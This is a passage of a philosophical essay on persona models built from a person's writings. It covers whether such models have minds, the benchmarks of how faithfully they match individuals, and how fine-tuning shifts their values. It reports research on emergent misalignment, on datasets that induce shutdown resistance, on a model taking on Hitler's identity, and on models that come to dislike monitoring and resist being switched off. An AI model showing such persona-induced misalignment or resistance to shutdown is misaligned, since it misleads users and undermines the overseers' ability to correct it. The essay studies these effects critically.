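A model that only imitates a person might still have a mind of its own. Keeling and Street (2026) argue this in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, using Dennett's test for beliefs. On this interpretationist view, a character has beliefs and desires if attributing them gives efficient, accurate and robust predictions that lower-level descriptions can't match. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball, Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, because the ball never does anything to correct them. A chatbot character does respond, so two people who wrongly expect it to grant a request will both learn from its refusal.

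Keeling and Street also think that the character exists in the conversation between the user and the model, so it can survive a change of server or even of model. They leave open whether it is conscious. Functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, reach a similar position for different reasons. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. Critics often reply that humanlike behaviour in language models isn't robust, an argument that *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines in detail. But robustness can vary between models, so it should be measured in each one.

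The functionalist reply works well for values. If a stable state in the model plays the same role that Ines's concern for honesty played in her, including in cases she never discussed, a functionalist can say that the model values honesty, without having to show that it is Ines or that it feels anything.

Keeling and Street's account gives much less support to the claim that Ines continues. The continuity they defend lasts for a single conversation and doesn't extend back to her life. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to the next. Nobody thinks that the new Roberts is the same person as the old one, so even if Ines's character has passed from a brain to a program, as a defender might say, it doesn't follow that Ines continues. If the user helps to create the character, the Ines who talks to her son is also partly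 his work. A son who expects his mother to be sharp with him may write messages that prompt a sharp reply.

Another of Keeling and Street's examples suggests that the character may not have a mind. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a Ruthless Queen and he as a bard. Callum can predict the game by attributing desires to the Queen, but he can predict it at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to have fun and has ideas about how the Queen behaves. Roberta's desires and ideas also explain what happens when she steps out of character. The two players' minds are enough to explain the game, so there is no need to suppose that the Queen has one too.

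Keeling and Street argue that a language model is unlike Roberta because it has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it produces. But the trained assistant is one of those characters, and it could play Ines as Roberta plays the Queen. Berczi and Kim, whose work Beckmann and Butlin cite, found that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which they had induced Voldemort more deeply doesn't. Suppose Ines loved to gossip about the neighbours, but her model keeps declining to discuss them on privacy grounds. Its behaviour would be best predicted by treating it as an assistant playing Ines, so by the interpretationist's standard the beliefs would be the assistant's.

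### What evidence would count

Interpretationists could settle whether to attribute a mind to the character by comparing two groups' predictions of the model's replies. One group would assume that the model has Ines's beliefs, and the other that an assistant is imitating her. If the second group always did at least as well, interpretationists should stop attributing a mind to the character. If the first group did better over a wide range of subjects, especially those on which Ines and the assistant would disagree, sceptics would have to explain why.

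Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin say that views based on personas will gain support if mind-like states depend on which persona is active, and lose it if they don't. They cite a study by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. The signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email when the model plays the ordinary assistant, but strong for phishing when it plays an evil persona. Researchers could run the same test while a model plays Ines, using tasks she enjoyed and the assistant doesn't favour. If the signal followed her tastes, and removing the relevant letters from the training data changed it, that would be evidence that the model had acquired a preference from her. This evidence should also matter to Campbell and colleagues, who call the absence of contentful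 states a reasonable presumption.

Annoni and colleagues would want to see Ines's friends fail to pick out her messages, and then see the model keep up the resemblance across the different parts of her life. Asking the model whether it is conscious is of little use. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes a kind of lie-detector test in which models that said they were conscious seemed to be telling the truth as they represented it, and models that denied it seemed to be lying. But the models might also have learned to represent themselves as conscious from human writing. It may be more useful to check whether a system has the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, though even a positive result would leave open whose consciousness it was.

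If the model turned out to be conscious, shared Ines's tastes and fooled her sister, an animalist could accept all this and still conclude that the model was somebody new who was remarkably like her. To change an animalist's mind, you would have to argue about Ines herself, perhaps by asking where she would be if surgeons moved her cerebrum into another woman's head.

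## How closely models match the people they are built from

Researchers use different tests for whether a model can pass as the person it was built from and whether it shares that person's tastes. In a recognition test, people read the model's messages or chat with it and try to tell it apart from the person. In a prediction test, researchers put the same questions to the model and the person and compare the answers. People use "fidelity" for success at either test, but a model that does well at one may do badly at the other.

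### Dennett and his imitation

The best-known early experiment tested whether readers could tell Daniel Dennett's answers from those of DigiDan, the model fine-tuned on his writings. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe it in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They put the same ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and collected four unedited answers from the model to each. Readers had to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to manage 80 per cent, but the 25 who took part managed 51 per cent. Readers of philosophy blogs managed 48 per cent, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

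Later writers have drawn opposite conclusions from this experiment. Annoni and colleagues cite it as evidence that judges could reliably tell the model from the man. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, cites it as evidence that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning, at least for non-specialist readers.

When experts had to pick Dennett's answer from a set that included four model answers, they chose his 51 per cent of the time and each model answer about 12 per cent of the time on average. If the model had matched him, they would have chosen each of the five answers about 20 per cent of the time. Experts could therefore detect a real difference, but not reliably, since they were wrong about half the time.

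The experiment also wasn't designed to test whether the model's answers matched Dennett's opinions. An answer can sound like Dennett but express a view he rejected, and the researchers warned that the model did not reliably represent his views. They also said they had not run a Turing test, in which a judge can ask their own questions. Dennett was a favourable subject because he had published for decades on the kinds of questions they asked, and few people leave a record like that.

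### Dividing by a person's own consistency

Prediction tests have used far more people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) modelled 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their childhood, family, work and views on society. The researchers put the transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and had the model answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They compared its answers with the person's own.

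People often quote the first version of this study as showing 85 per cent accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is a normalised accuracy, which is the rate at which the model agreed with the person divided by the rate at which the person agreed with their own earlier answers. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks after the first survey, and many of their answers had changed. The researchers adjusted for this because it would be unfair to expect a model to predict an answer that the person might not give twice. The models therefore gave the same answer as their source person less than 85 per cent of the time.

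Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and now report the raw figures. The right-hand column below shows each figure divided by 79.5, the participants' own consistency.

| How the answers were produced | Agreement with the person (%) | Normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 | 44 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
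| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4 | 76 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Normalising raises every score, including the scores of methods that use no information about the individual. Predicting the most popular answer to each question for all 1,052 people would score 75 per cent. A figure of 85 or 87 per cent therefore makes the match seem closer to complete than it is. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency a model closes. The interview closes half of the gap, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds, which is a substantial gain from a single afternoon of someone's time.

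A person's consistency isn't an upper limit on a model's accuracy either. Suppose Ines, when asked whether most people can be trusted, says no 90 per cent of the time and yes 10 per cent of the time, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicts no will match her 90 per cent of the time, because its answer doesn't vary with her mood, so its normalised accuracy will be about 110 per cent (0.9 ÷ 0.82). A model that scored 100 per cent could therefore still have room to improve.

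### Answers that anybody could have guessed

Suppose a survey has ten yes-or-no questions, and Ines sides with the majority on eight of them. A program that always gives the majority answer would score 80 per cent as a model of her. If she would repeat nine of her ten answers two weeks later, the program's normalised score would be 89 per cent. Yet it contains no information about her, and it gets both of her minority answers wrong. Unlike most people, she sees harm in a charity holding a dinner for its donors, and she would not leave her house to her children. Her family might well want a model's help with those two questions, since they could have guessed her other eight answers.

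Now suppose a second model gets both of the unusual answers right but makes three mistakes on the rest. Its overall score is 70 per cent, so it ranks below a program that would give the same ten answers for anyone in the country.

Researchers can avoid this by separately scoring the answers that differ from the most common one. Park and colleagues' totals allow a rough estimate of those scores. Their participants gave uncommon answers about 41 per cent of the time. Even if the model with interview and survey data got every common answer right, it needed a third of the uncommon ones to reach its total of 72.8 per cent. It must therefore have learned a good deal about individuals. The model given only demographic facts could have reached its total with fewer than 3 per cent of the uncommon answers right.

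They also compared each simulation with the same model's answers when it had no information about the person. For 200 participants, the simulation given demographic facts agreed with these generic answers 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent. When it was also given the person's interview and survey answers, it agreed with the generic answers 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. A model that has captured an individual should agree more with that person than with the generic answers. Di Cursi and colleagues compared their personality predictions with similar baselines and likewise concluded that a low average error isn't evidence of individualised behaviour. In their tests, GPT-4 came closest to showing such behaviour, and only for some traits.

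### Nineteen studies and a correlation of 0.20

Peng and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. They made each twin by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked it new questions on subjects from politics and privacy to storytelling and luxury goods.

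The accuracy score measured how close a twin's answers were to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and only slightly above the 0.734 for the base model given no personal data. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, too small a difference from the full twins to distinguish from chance.

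Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose exactly in line with the people's, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The average was 0.20 with the full personal data and 0.145 with demographic facts alone. The full data helped more on this measure, but 0.20 is still low. They compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

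This study and the interview study can both be right. In an earlier test, digital twins from the same project achieved a normalised accuracy of 88 per cent, slightly higher than the interview study's 85 per cent. Much the same twins can therefore have a high normalised accuracy and a low correlation, mostly because the two numbers measure different things.

A model can gain accuracy by predicting what people have in common, but its correlation depends on how well it predicts the differences between them. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while one given all the available data might answer 3 and 5. Both are off by one point for each person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second pair of answers shows which person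 feels less in control. In one of their studies, personal data raised the correlation on this question from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy hardly changed.

Researchers also calculate correlations in different ways. The first version of the interview study reported correlations across questions for each participant, while Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across participants for each question. Nearly everybody thinks that drunk driving is worse than jaywalking. If a model reproduced only such widely shared judgments, its answers would correlate well with Ines's across a long list of offences, and equally well with her neighbour's, but they would not show which of the two women was stricter.

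The questions differed too. A two-hour conversation about someone's life covers much of the same ground as a survey about religion, family and politics. Peng's team wrote new studies on subjects that the twins' 500 answers might barely cover. They also complained that nobody outside the interview project could check how much the interviews had revealed of the survey answers. The later version of that project partly addresses this complaint. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions, removed 27 survey questions that overlapped, and still found the gain.

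A better language model is probably part of the explanation, but it is unlikely to be all of it. When Peng's team tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none did better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Together, the two projects suggest that a model built from someone's account of their life can predict their attitudes fairly well on subjects the account covers, and much less well on others. Park and two of his co-authors have founded a company that develops such simulations, which is relevant when choosing between the projects' headline figures, though they collected their data before the company existed.

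Some of the weaknesses that Peng's team found matter especially for values. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the others. The twins were more inclined than their humans to believe that people are fair, and more willing to pay taxes so that everybody could have better healthcare. These may be admirable opinions, but they were the base model's, given in somebody else's name. Accuracy was also higher for people with moderate political views, and for people with more education and money. The people with the most distinctive convictions may therefore get the worst models. (In Park and colleagues' newer simulations, the gaps by education and income were smaller, and there was almost no political slant.)

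### What friends notice

Ines's sister would probably notice whether a model wrote the way Ines does, but she wouldn't judge it by its survey answers. Several teams have tested models on people like her.

Guo and colleagues call their version the Individual Turing Test. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the volunteer's real reply to a message alongside five replies written by models. Five strangers who had read a basic profile of the volunteer did the same. The strangers ranked one model's replies above the real ones, while the friends put the real replies first most often. This agrees with the Dennett experiment, where people without a background in philosophy could hardly tell the model's answers from Dennett's. A stranger can only judge whether a message sounds like something that sort of person would write. Seven friends of one volunteer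 is a very small panel, though, and all the models were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 12 individuals in live conversation with 114 people who knew them. Each participant chatted for three minutes at a time with either the person they knew or an imitation, then said whether it was human or AI. The best imitation, a small open model fine-tuned on the individual's messages and given a searchable memory of their past, passed as the real person in 44 per cent of conversations. The best model that used prompting alone passed in 25 per cent. Participants judged the real person to be human in only 71 per cent. Fine-tuning on 500 examples matched the best prompted model, at an estimated computing cost of less than five dollars.

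Wellyanto and colleagues published the most recent of these tests, the Personal Imitation Game, in November 2026. An interrogator exchanges messages with two players, the target and an impersonator, and tries to identify the target. Everyone involved knows the target. In the first 30 rounds, both players were human, and interrogators were right in 17. The researchers then added the system built from ten years of the lead author's messages. In 10 rounds, the system and one of his friends both pretended to be him, and interrogators chose the system in 7. In another 20, the system played against the lead author himself, and interrogators chose him in 13.

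The samples are too small to show that the machine imitates the man better than his friends do, or that it can't yet beat the man himself. Guessing could easily produce any of the three results, as the researchers emphasise. The thirteen wins out of twenty are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent. The human rounds also make a pass hard to interpret. If friends do little better than chance at telling a friend from a human impostor, their failure to detect a machine doesn't show that the machine is a close match.

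The interrogators' observations may be more useful than the scores. In the human rounds, they relied mainly on word choice, spelling and emoji habits, and signs that someone was conscientious or outgoing. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. The system imitated the lead author's style but exaggerated it. One friend complained of too many emojis, and another noticed that it said "let's gooooo" much too early in the conversation. Another friend judged it on character, becoming suspicious when it didn't object to the players being called incompetent, because the real man would have argued. The researchers point out, however, that they had prompted the system to stay on topic, which may have discouraged it from arguing.

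### Voice and opinion

In recognition tests, a model's voice counts for more than its opinions. In the test by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning was better at matching the volunteer's style, and retrieval was better at matching the volunteer's opinions. The friends preferred models that combined the two, but when they compared fine-tuning alone with retrieval alone, they ranked the fine-tuned reply higher 61 per cent of the time.

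The figures from Shi and colleagues suggest the same. Adding a memory to their fully fine-tuned model raised its pass rate from 42 to 44 per cent, which is well within the margin of error. The memory seemed to help when the set topic called for personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, but it didn't help with topics like whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, tests these abilities separately. It gives models the past posts, messages or lines of thousands of social-media users, Telegram users and characters from novels. In one task, the model has to pick the person's actual reply from four candidates. GPT-5 was right 71 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 76 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On a subset that people also attempted, the majority vote of the human judges was right 66 per cent of the time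 and GPT-5 60 per cent.

Models are worse at writing what a person would say than at recognising it. When GPT-5 wrote a reply, a judge comparing it with the candidates matched it to the real one only 48.5 per cent of the time. The judge was also GPT-5, so this figure depends on its standard for a good match. Of the abilities that Du and colleagues distinguished, models did best on vocabulary and consistency of opinion, and were weak on tone and on remembering facts about the person.

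### What a good score shows about values

Existing tests give different amounts of evidence about whether a model repeats what someone said, predicts what they would choose, or follows their values in new cases.

Repetition is the easiest to check, because the person's words are on record, but overall scores don't measure it well. In the interview study, the transcript contained the answer to only about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on whatever other information it had about people. A good survey score therefore combines repeating, inferring and guessing. Comparing a model's statements with Ines's letters one at a time is a better way to check whether it repeats her faithfully.

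The evidence that models can predict people is strongest for the attitudes people report in surveys, and appears much weaker for how they act. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the model with interview and survey data were off by 0.29 on average. Those from the model with only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so their behaviour was consistent enough for a better model to predict more accurately.

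Two hours of conversation about someone's life did not help the model predict whether they would share their money. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect what they do. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to carry on a person's generosity or fairness. It is also a reason not to assume that good survey scores will carry over to other decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment.

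There is much less evidence about guidance. A model can give the same answer as the person for a different reason. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a volunteer preferred big cities to small ones for the variety of people and experiences. The model's best reply also chose big cities, but because small ones were too slow. A test that counted only the choice of city would have recorded a match, but the two reasons would favour different answers to a job offer in a slow city full of interesting people.

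The interview study came closer to testing guidance with five published experiments in which the researchers varied the facts of a case. In one, they varied whether someone had intended a harm, to see how this affected the blame people assigned. The models generally responded to the changes in the same direction as people, but far too strongly. Across the five experiments, the model with interview and survey data typically exaggerated the effect about fivefold, and the model with demographic facts exaggerated it about eightfold. Each participant saw only one version of each case, so the results can show how much a change of facts affects people on average, but not whether it affects Ines and her model in the same way.

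None of these studies gives the same person both versions. Suppose Ines refuses to support a charity that spends its donations on a lavish dinner. The tester could describe the same charity and dinner, but with a restaurant paying for the food. If she objects to waste, she may now be willing to give, but a model that has learned only that she dislikes charity dinners will refuse again.

The tester could prepare forty questions in twenty such pairs and have Ines answer them before the model does. If her answer changed in every pair, a model that always gave the same answer to both questions in a pair would get half the questions right but none of the pairs, so the tester should score the pairs. A model that guessed would get about a quarter of the pairs right. The test would also need pairs in which the change matters to most people but not to Ines, to catch a model that was following common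 opinion.

Ines should answer everything again a fortnight later, so that the tester can set aside the pairs where her answer changes. The tester should also run the base model on the test, because ordinary good sense might be enough for many of the pairs. If the persona model did clearly better, the tester could rebuild it without the letters in which she discusses charity and see whether the advantage disappeared. The test requires Ines's own answers, so somebody would have to run it while she was alive and well enough to give them.

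## How a model's values change with further training, and a person's with time

If Ines takes this test and her model passes, the result applies only to that version of the model and to Ines as she was that fortnight. The developer may later train the model on newer letters, or for a purpose unrelated to her, and Ines will keep changing her mind.

Value drift is any change over time in what a person or a model favours, whether or not anyone chose it. *VISA* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an unintended shift in a model's values when developers fine-tune it to teach it facts. The shift is hard to avoid because a model's knowledge and values depend on the same weights.

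### How narrow training changes broad traits

Jan Betley was fine-tuning a model on insecure code for another experiment when, by chance, he asked it about its alignment, meaning how well its aims fit what people want from it. It replied that it was misaligned. Betley and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. The resulting model expressed anti-human views, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice on subjects unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin report that it gave misaligned answers to 50 per cent of the evaluation questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

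Later experiments have found lower rates but the same pattern. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using 5,400 examples from each field. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate never exceeded 0.42 per cent for models trained on good advice from the same fields.

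A base model has learned from the writing of many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Training it to produce flawed code could teach it a narrow habit about code, or make it write more like a malicious person in general, which also makes flawed code more likely. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the second change reduces the model's training errors faster. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would do well at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

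Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, found a way to measure such shifts. They prompted a model to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to suppress it, and compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The difference is called a persona vector. Adding a multiple of this vector v to an activation h, which gives h + sv, strengthens the trait when s is positive and weakens it when s is negative. Fine-tuning can have the same effect, because even a small set of extra weights can learn to add a fixed multiple of v at every step.

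OpenAI's researchers found a direction in GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that the direction represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a similar feature in a well-behaved model, 62 per cent of its answers became misaligned, compared with the 35 per cent that fine-tuning had produced. The change can be just as easy to undo. OpenAI's researchers brought a model trained on insecure code back to zero misalignment with 120 examples of secure code.

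How far a trait spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field and tested them in others. Let p be the share of unsafe answers in the training field and q the share in another field. The results lay close to a straight line, Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + bΦ⁻¹(p), where the function Φ⁻¹ stretches differences near 0 and 1. Changing the length or speed of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the trait spread less only when the model had learned it less well.

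Changing which layers they trained did help with advice on medicine and home repairs, where the slope b was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. But flattery appeared about as often in new fields as in the training field, whichever layers they trained. A developer who taught Ines's model to flatter her old colleagues would probably end up with a model that flattered everybody.

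The prompt used in training also affects how widely a new behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models under 15 prompts. The further a prompt moved a model from its default assistant, as measured by the model's internal activations, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for one family of models and 0.59 for the other. Training on Ines's letters under a prompt that names her might therefore keep her habits out of the default assistant. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training of the default assistant made later behaviours spread more widely, so the effect of Ines's letters could depend on how the company had trained the model beforehand.

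Most training data may be harmless. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on school mathematics usually shifted its scores for traits such as narcissism by no more than the margin of error, and that methods which penalise movement away from the original model caused almost no shift. But harmless data can be hard to identify. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that each induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined some of the datasets correctly predicted an induced behaviour in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent.

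Ye and colleagues searched for these datasets, so the number they found doesn't show how common such data are. But they cite a real case in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it less honest, and its developer found out only after release. If specialists are this poor at foreseeing side effects, Ines can't check for them by reading through her letters.

### Where a persona's values come from

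Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, that were individually harmless and did not identify him. The models took on his identity and answered unrelated questions in character. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) then trained GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts. When asked for its name, birthplace and parents' names, the model answered as Hitler 71 per cent of the time after two passes through the data and 99 per cent after five. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified as Hitler without any fine-tuning when its prompt included about ten of the facts. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53.

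The facts contained no political opinions, so they must have come from the base model, which already had detailed knowledge of Hitler. The effect seems to need such knowledge. When Berczi and colleagues filled prompts with German cities, Israeli dishes or outdated bird names, which had shifted models in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, they saw essentially no change of persona.

The base model has learned nothing about Ines, but it has learned about retired bookkeepers and people who write careful letters about the price of butter. Her letters might evoke a stock character with opinions on crime and modern art that Ines has never held. This is a conjecture, because these experiments used famous people, but there is some evidence for it. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) describes steering models with a "personal" vector for each user. Only 0.4 per cent of the vector's energy,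 a measure of its size, was specific to the individual, and the rest was common to the users. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before narrow training help predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

A developer could test the conjecture by training a second model on letters from an invented bookkeeper of the same age and town. If both models gave the same opinion on a subject that neither set of letters mentioned, the opinion probably came from the base model.

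People also often write "I feel" and "I hope" in letters. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes how Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on claims of being conscious. The models then expressed sadness about being shut down, a dislike of monitoring and a wish for lasting memory, none of which appeared in the training text. The shift was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models. If training on a person's letters has a similar effect, Ines's model might beg her son not to switch it off, even though she had told him she'd had a good life and wanted no fuss.

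How deeply a model holds the opinions it expresses can depend on how it was trained. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports fine-tuning a model on 300 answers in the voice of each of several historical characters. The model gave the character's identity 98 per cent of the time, but when challenged it defended the character's outdated beliefs only 14 per cent of the time. Emergently misaligned models defended false claims 56 per cent of the time, and their internal representation of what is true shifted by 0.28 on a scale from false to true, compared with 0.05 for the role-playing model. A more thorough method, which trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on its own descriptions of itself as that character, got the model to defend the character's beliefs 62 per cent of the time. A developer who trains a model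 to be Ines only on answers in her voice may therefore change its convictions less than one who carelessly trains it on bad advice.

Unedited letters may be safer to train on than processed ones. Vetter and colleagues traced the misaligned features to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. A language model that turns someone's letters into practice conversations may likewise add more than a convenient format.

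### When the persona's prompt disappears

A persona can also vanish without any training. In February 2026 an always-on assistant called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro, who describes the case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), first suspected the automated "heartbeat" messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for things to do, but the cause was a software fault. The program supplied the prompt describing Paul when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the whole conversation was still there.

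Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault deliberately. When the program supplied the prompt at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it supplied the prompt only at the start, 37 of 40 failed, for instance because the agent treated Paul as a third party or didn't recognise that the user was talking to it. When the prompt was missing, the result also depended on what the agent had seen before. In 20 sessions where it had already talked with a person and the conversation strongly reflected Paul's character, it never treated Paul as someone else. In ten sessions where it had seen only a single heartbeat message, it failed every time.

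When the user objected, 13 of the 37 agents went back to talking normally, but this was poor evidence that Paul was back. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had recovered in this way, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as the persona, and most of the others said they were Claude. By comparison, all 17 agents that had kept the prompt answered as the persona. Fraile Navarro adopted the scoring scheme used for these counts after the scorers disagreed about the original one, which gave similar results of 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, restoring the prompt partway through a conversation brought Paul back in all five sessions.

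The experiment used one model and tested who was speaking, so it doesn't show whether the agent's values also changed. Still, if Ines's model lost its prompt, her old colleagues might get friendly, well-informed letters that reflected the assistant's judgement instead of hers, and they would have little reason to ask who was writing. Fine-tuning offers some protection. In the long simulated discussions of *Point of Order*, a measure of how recognisable each speaker was drifted by an average of 0.080 for fine-tuned models and 0.128 for models with only a prompt. The fine-tuned speakers often became more recognisable as the discussion went on.

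### Fourteen small updates

Paul disappeared suddenly, but a model can also change so gradually that nobody notices. Suppose Ines's developer updates her model every month, each time starting from the latest version, and each update keeps 95 per cent of the remaining connections to the first version. After n updates, the share left is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51.3 per cent after 13 updates and 48.8 per cent after 14. The model has therefore lost over half its connections to the first version after 14 months, though each version is very similar to the one before.

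Real updates won't remove the same share every time, and emergent misalignment shows that one short training run can change a great deal. Even if a more careful developer kept 99 per cent of the connections at each update, fewer than half would be left after 69 updates. The losses accumulate because each update starts from the previous version. If the developer went back to the original base model and the original letters each time, one month's errors wouldn't pass to the next.

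A continuity theorist can say that the fourteenth version is the same persona as the first, since an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. The chain would still hold after 60 updates, when less than 5 per cent of the original connections remained. However, the theorist might object to how the changes were caused. An update that rewrites weights may replace old states for reasons that don't come from those states, like the mid-conversation switch of models that Beckmann and Butlin discuss. And even an unbroken chain between versions wouldn't connect them to Ines if the first version was never continuous with her.

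Reductionists would ask which connections had been lost. Once we know everything that has changed, they would find it unhelpful to ask whether the fourteenth version is really the same persona. Parfit would have been glad to lose his fear of flying, and Ines may not mind if her model forgets her views on buses. But if it lost her honesty in the first update, keeping the other 95 per cent would do little to reassure her.

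A narrative theorist would judge changes in values by whether they make sense as parts of one life. Over the years Ines might support a charity, discover that it had cheated her, give up on charities and then start her own. She would share few opinions with her earlier self, but she could explain each change. A developer's log would record when the model changed and what data it was trained on, but the changes might have no explanation in Ines's life. If the model gave one anyway, its explanation would fail Schechtman's reality constraint because it would describe events that never happened.

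### The nobleman and his wife

The developer could avoid all this by never updating the model, but Ines would still change. If she kept 95 per cent of her remaining connections each year, after 14 years a model that had matched her perfectly at the start would share fewer than half of its connections with her. It might still sound exactly like her, and a son who stood to gain from her old opinions could claim that the model was the real Ines and that his mother had lost her way.

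Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman shows why someone might want an earlier opinion to override a later one. A young socialist expects to inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He considers his ideals essential to him, and if he loses them, he wants her to regard the man he has become as his "corrupted later self".

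Suppose that in middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older man can't release her from it. Parfit often speaks of successive selves when the connections between two parts of a life have grown weak, but this is only a way of talking, since the two are numerically one man. The weak connection also can't help the wife decide whom to side with. It is equally weak in both directions, so it doesn't show which of them has the better values.

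A persona model trained on the young man's letters would remind her of his arguments whenever her husband pressed her, but it would add little authority to them, since her duty comes from the promise. It might also be worse than she is at recognising an exception. For example, her husband might learn that the estate carries heavy debts, which the peasants would have to take on, and want to delay the gift until he has paid off the debts. The young man would probably have agreed, because he wanted the peasants to be better off. His wife can recognise this, but a model that had learned only his refusals might not.

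### Growth and corruption

The debts matter because the young man himself could have accepted them as a reason to change the plan. If the older man has only grown used to comfort, he has no such reason, and his wife can fairly call the change corruption. People are good at finding reasons for what suits them, so she might ask whether his argument would have persuaded him if he'd had nothing to gain. But some good changes don't begin with an argument. A man may become more patient by looking after a sick child, and be able to explain what he has learned only much later, if at all.

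By this standard, emergent misalignment is a clear case of corruption. Wrong answers about car maintenance give no reason to rob a bank. The nearest human comparison may be Phineas Gage, a railway worker whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss. After an iron rod went through the front of his brain, he changed from responsible to impulsive. He had no reason for the change, though he was still the same person.

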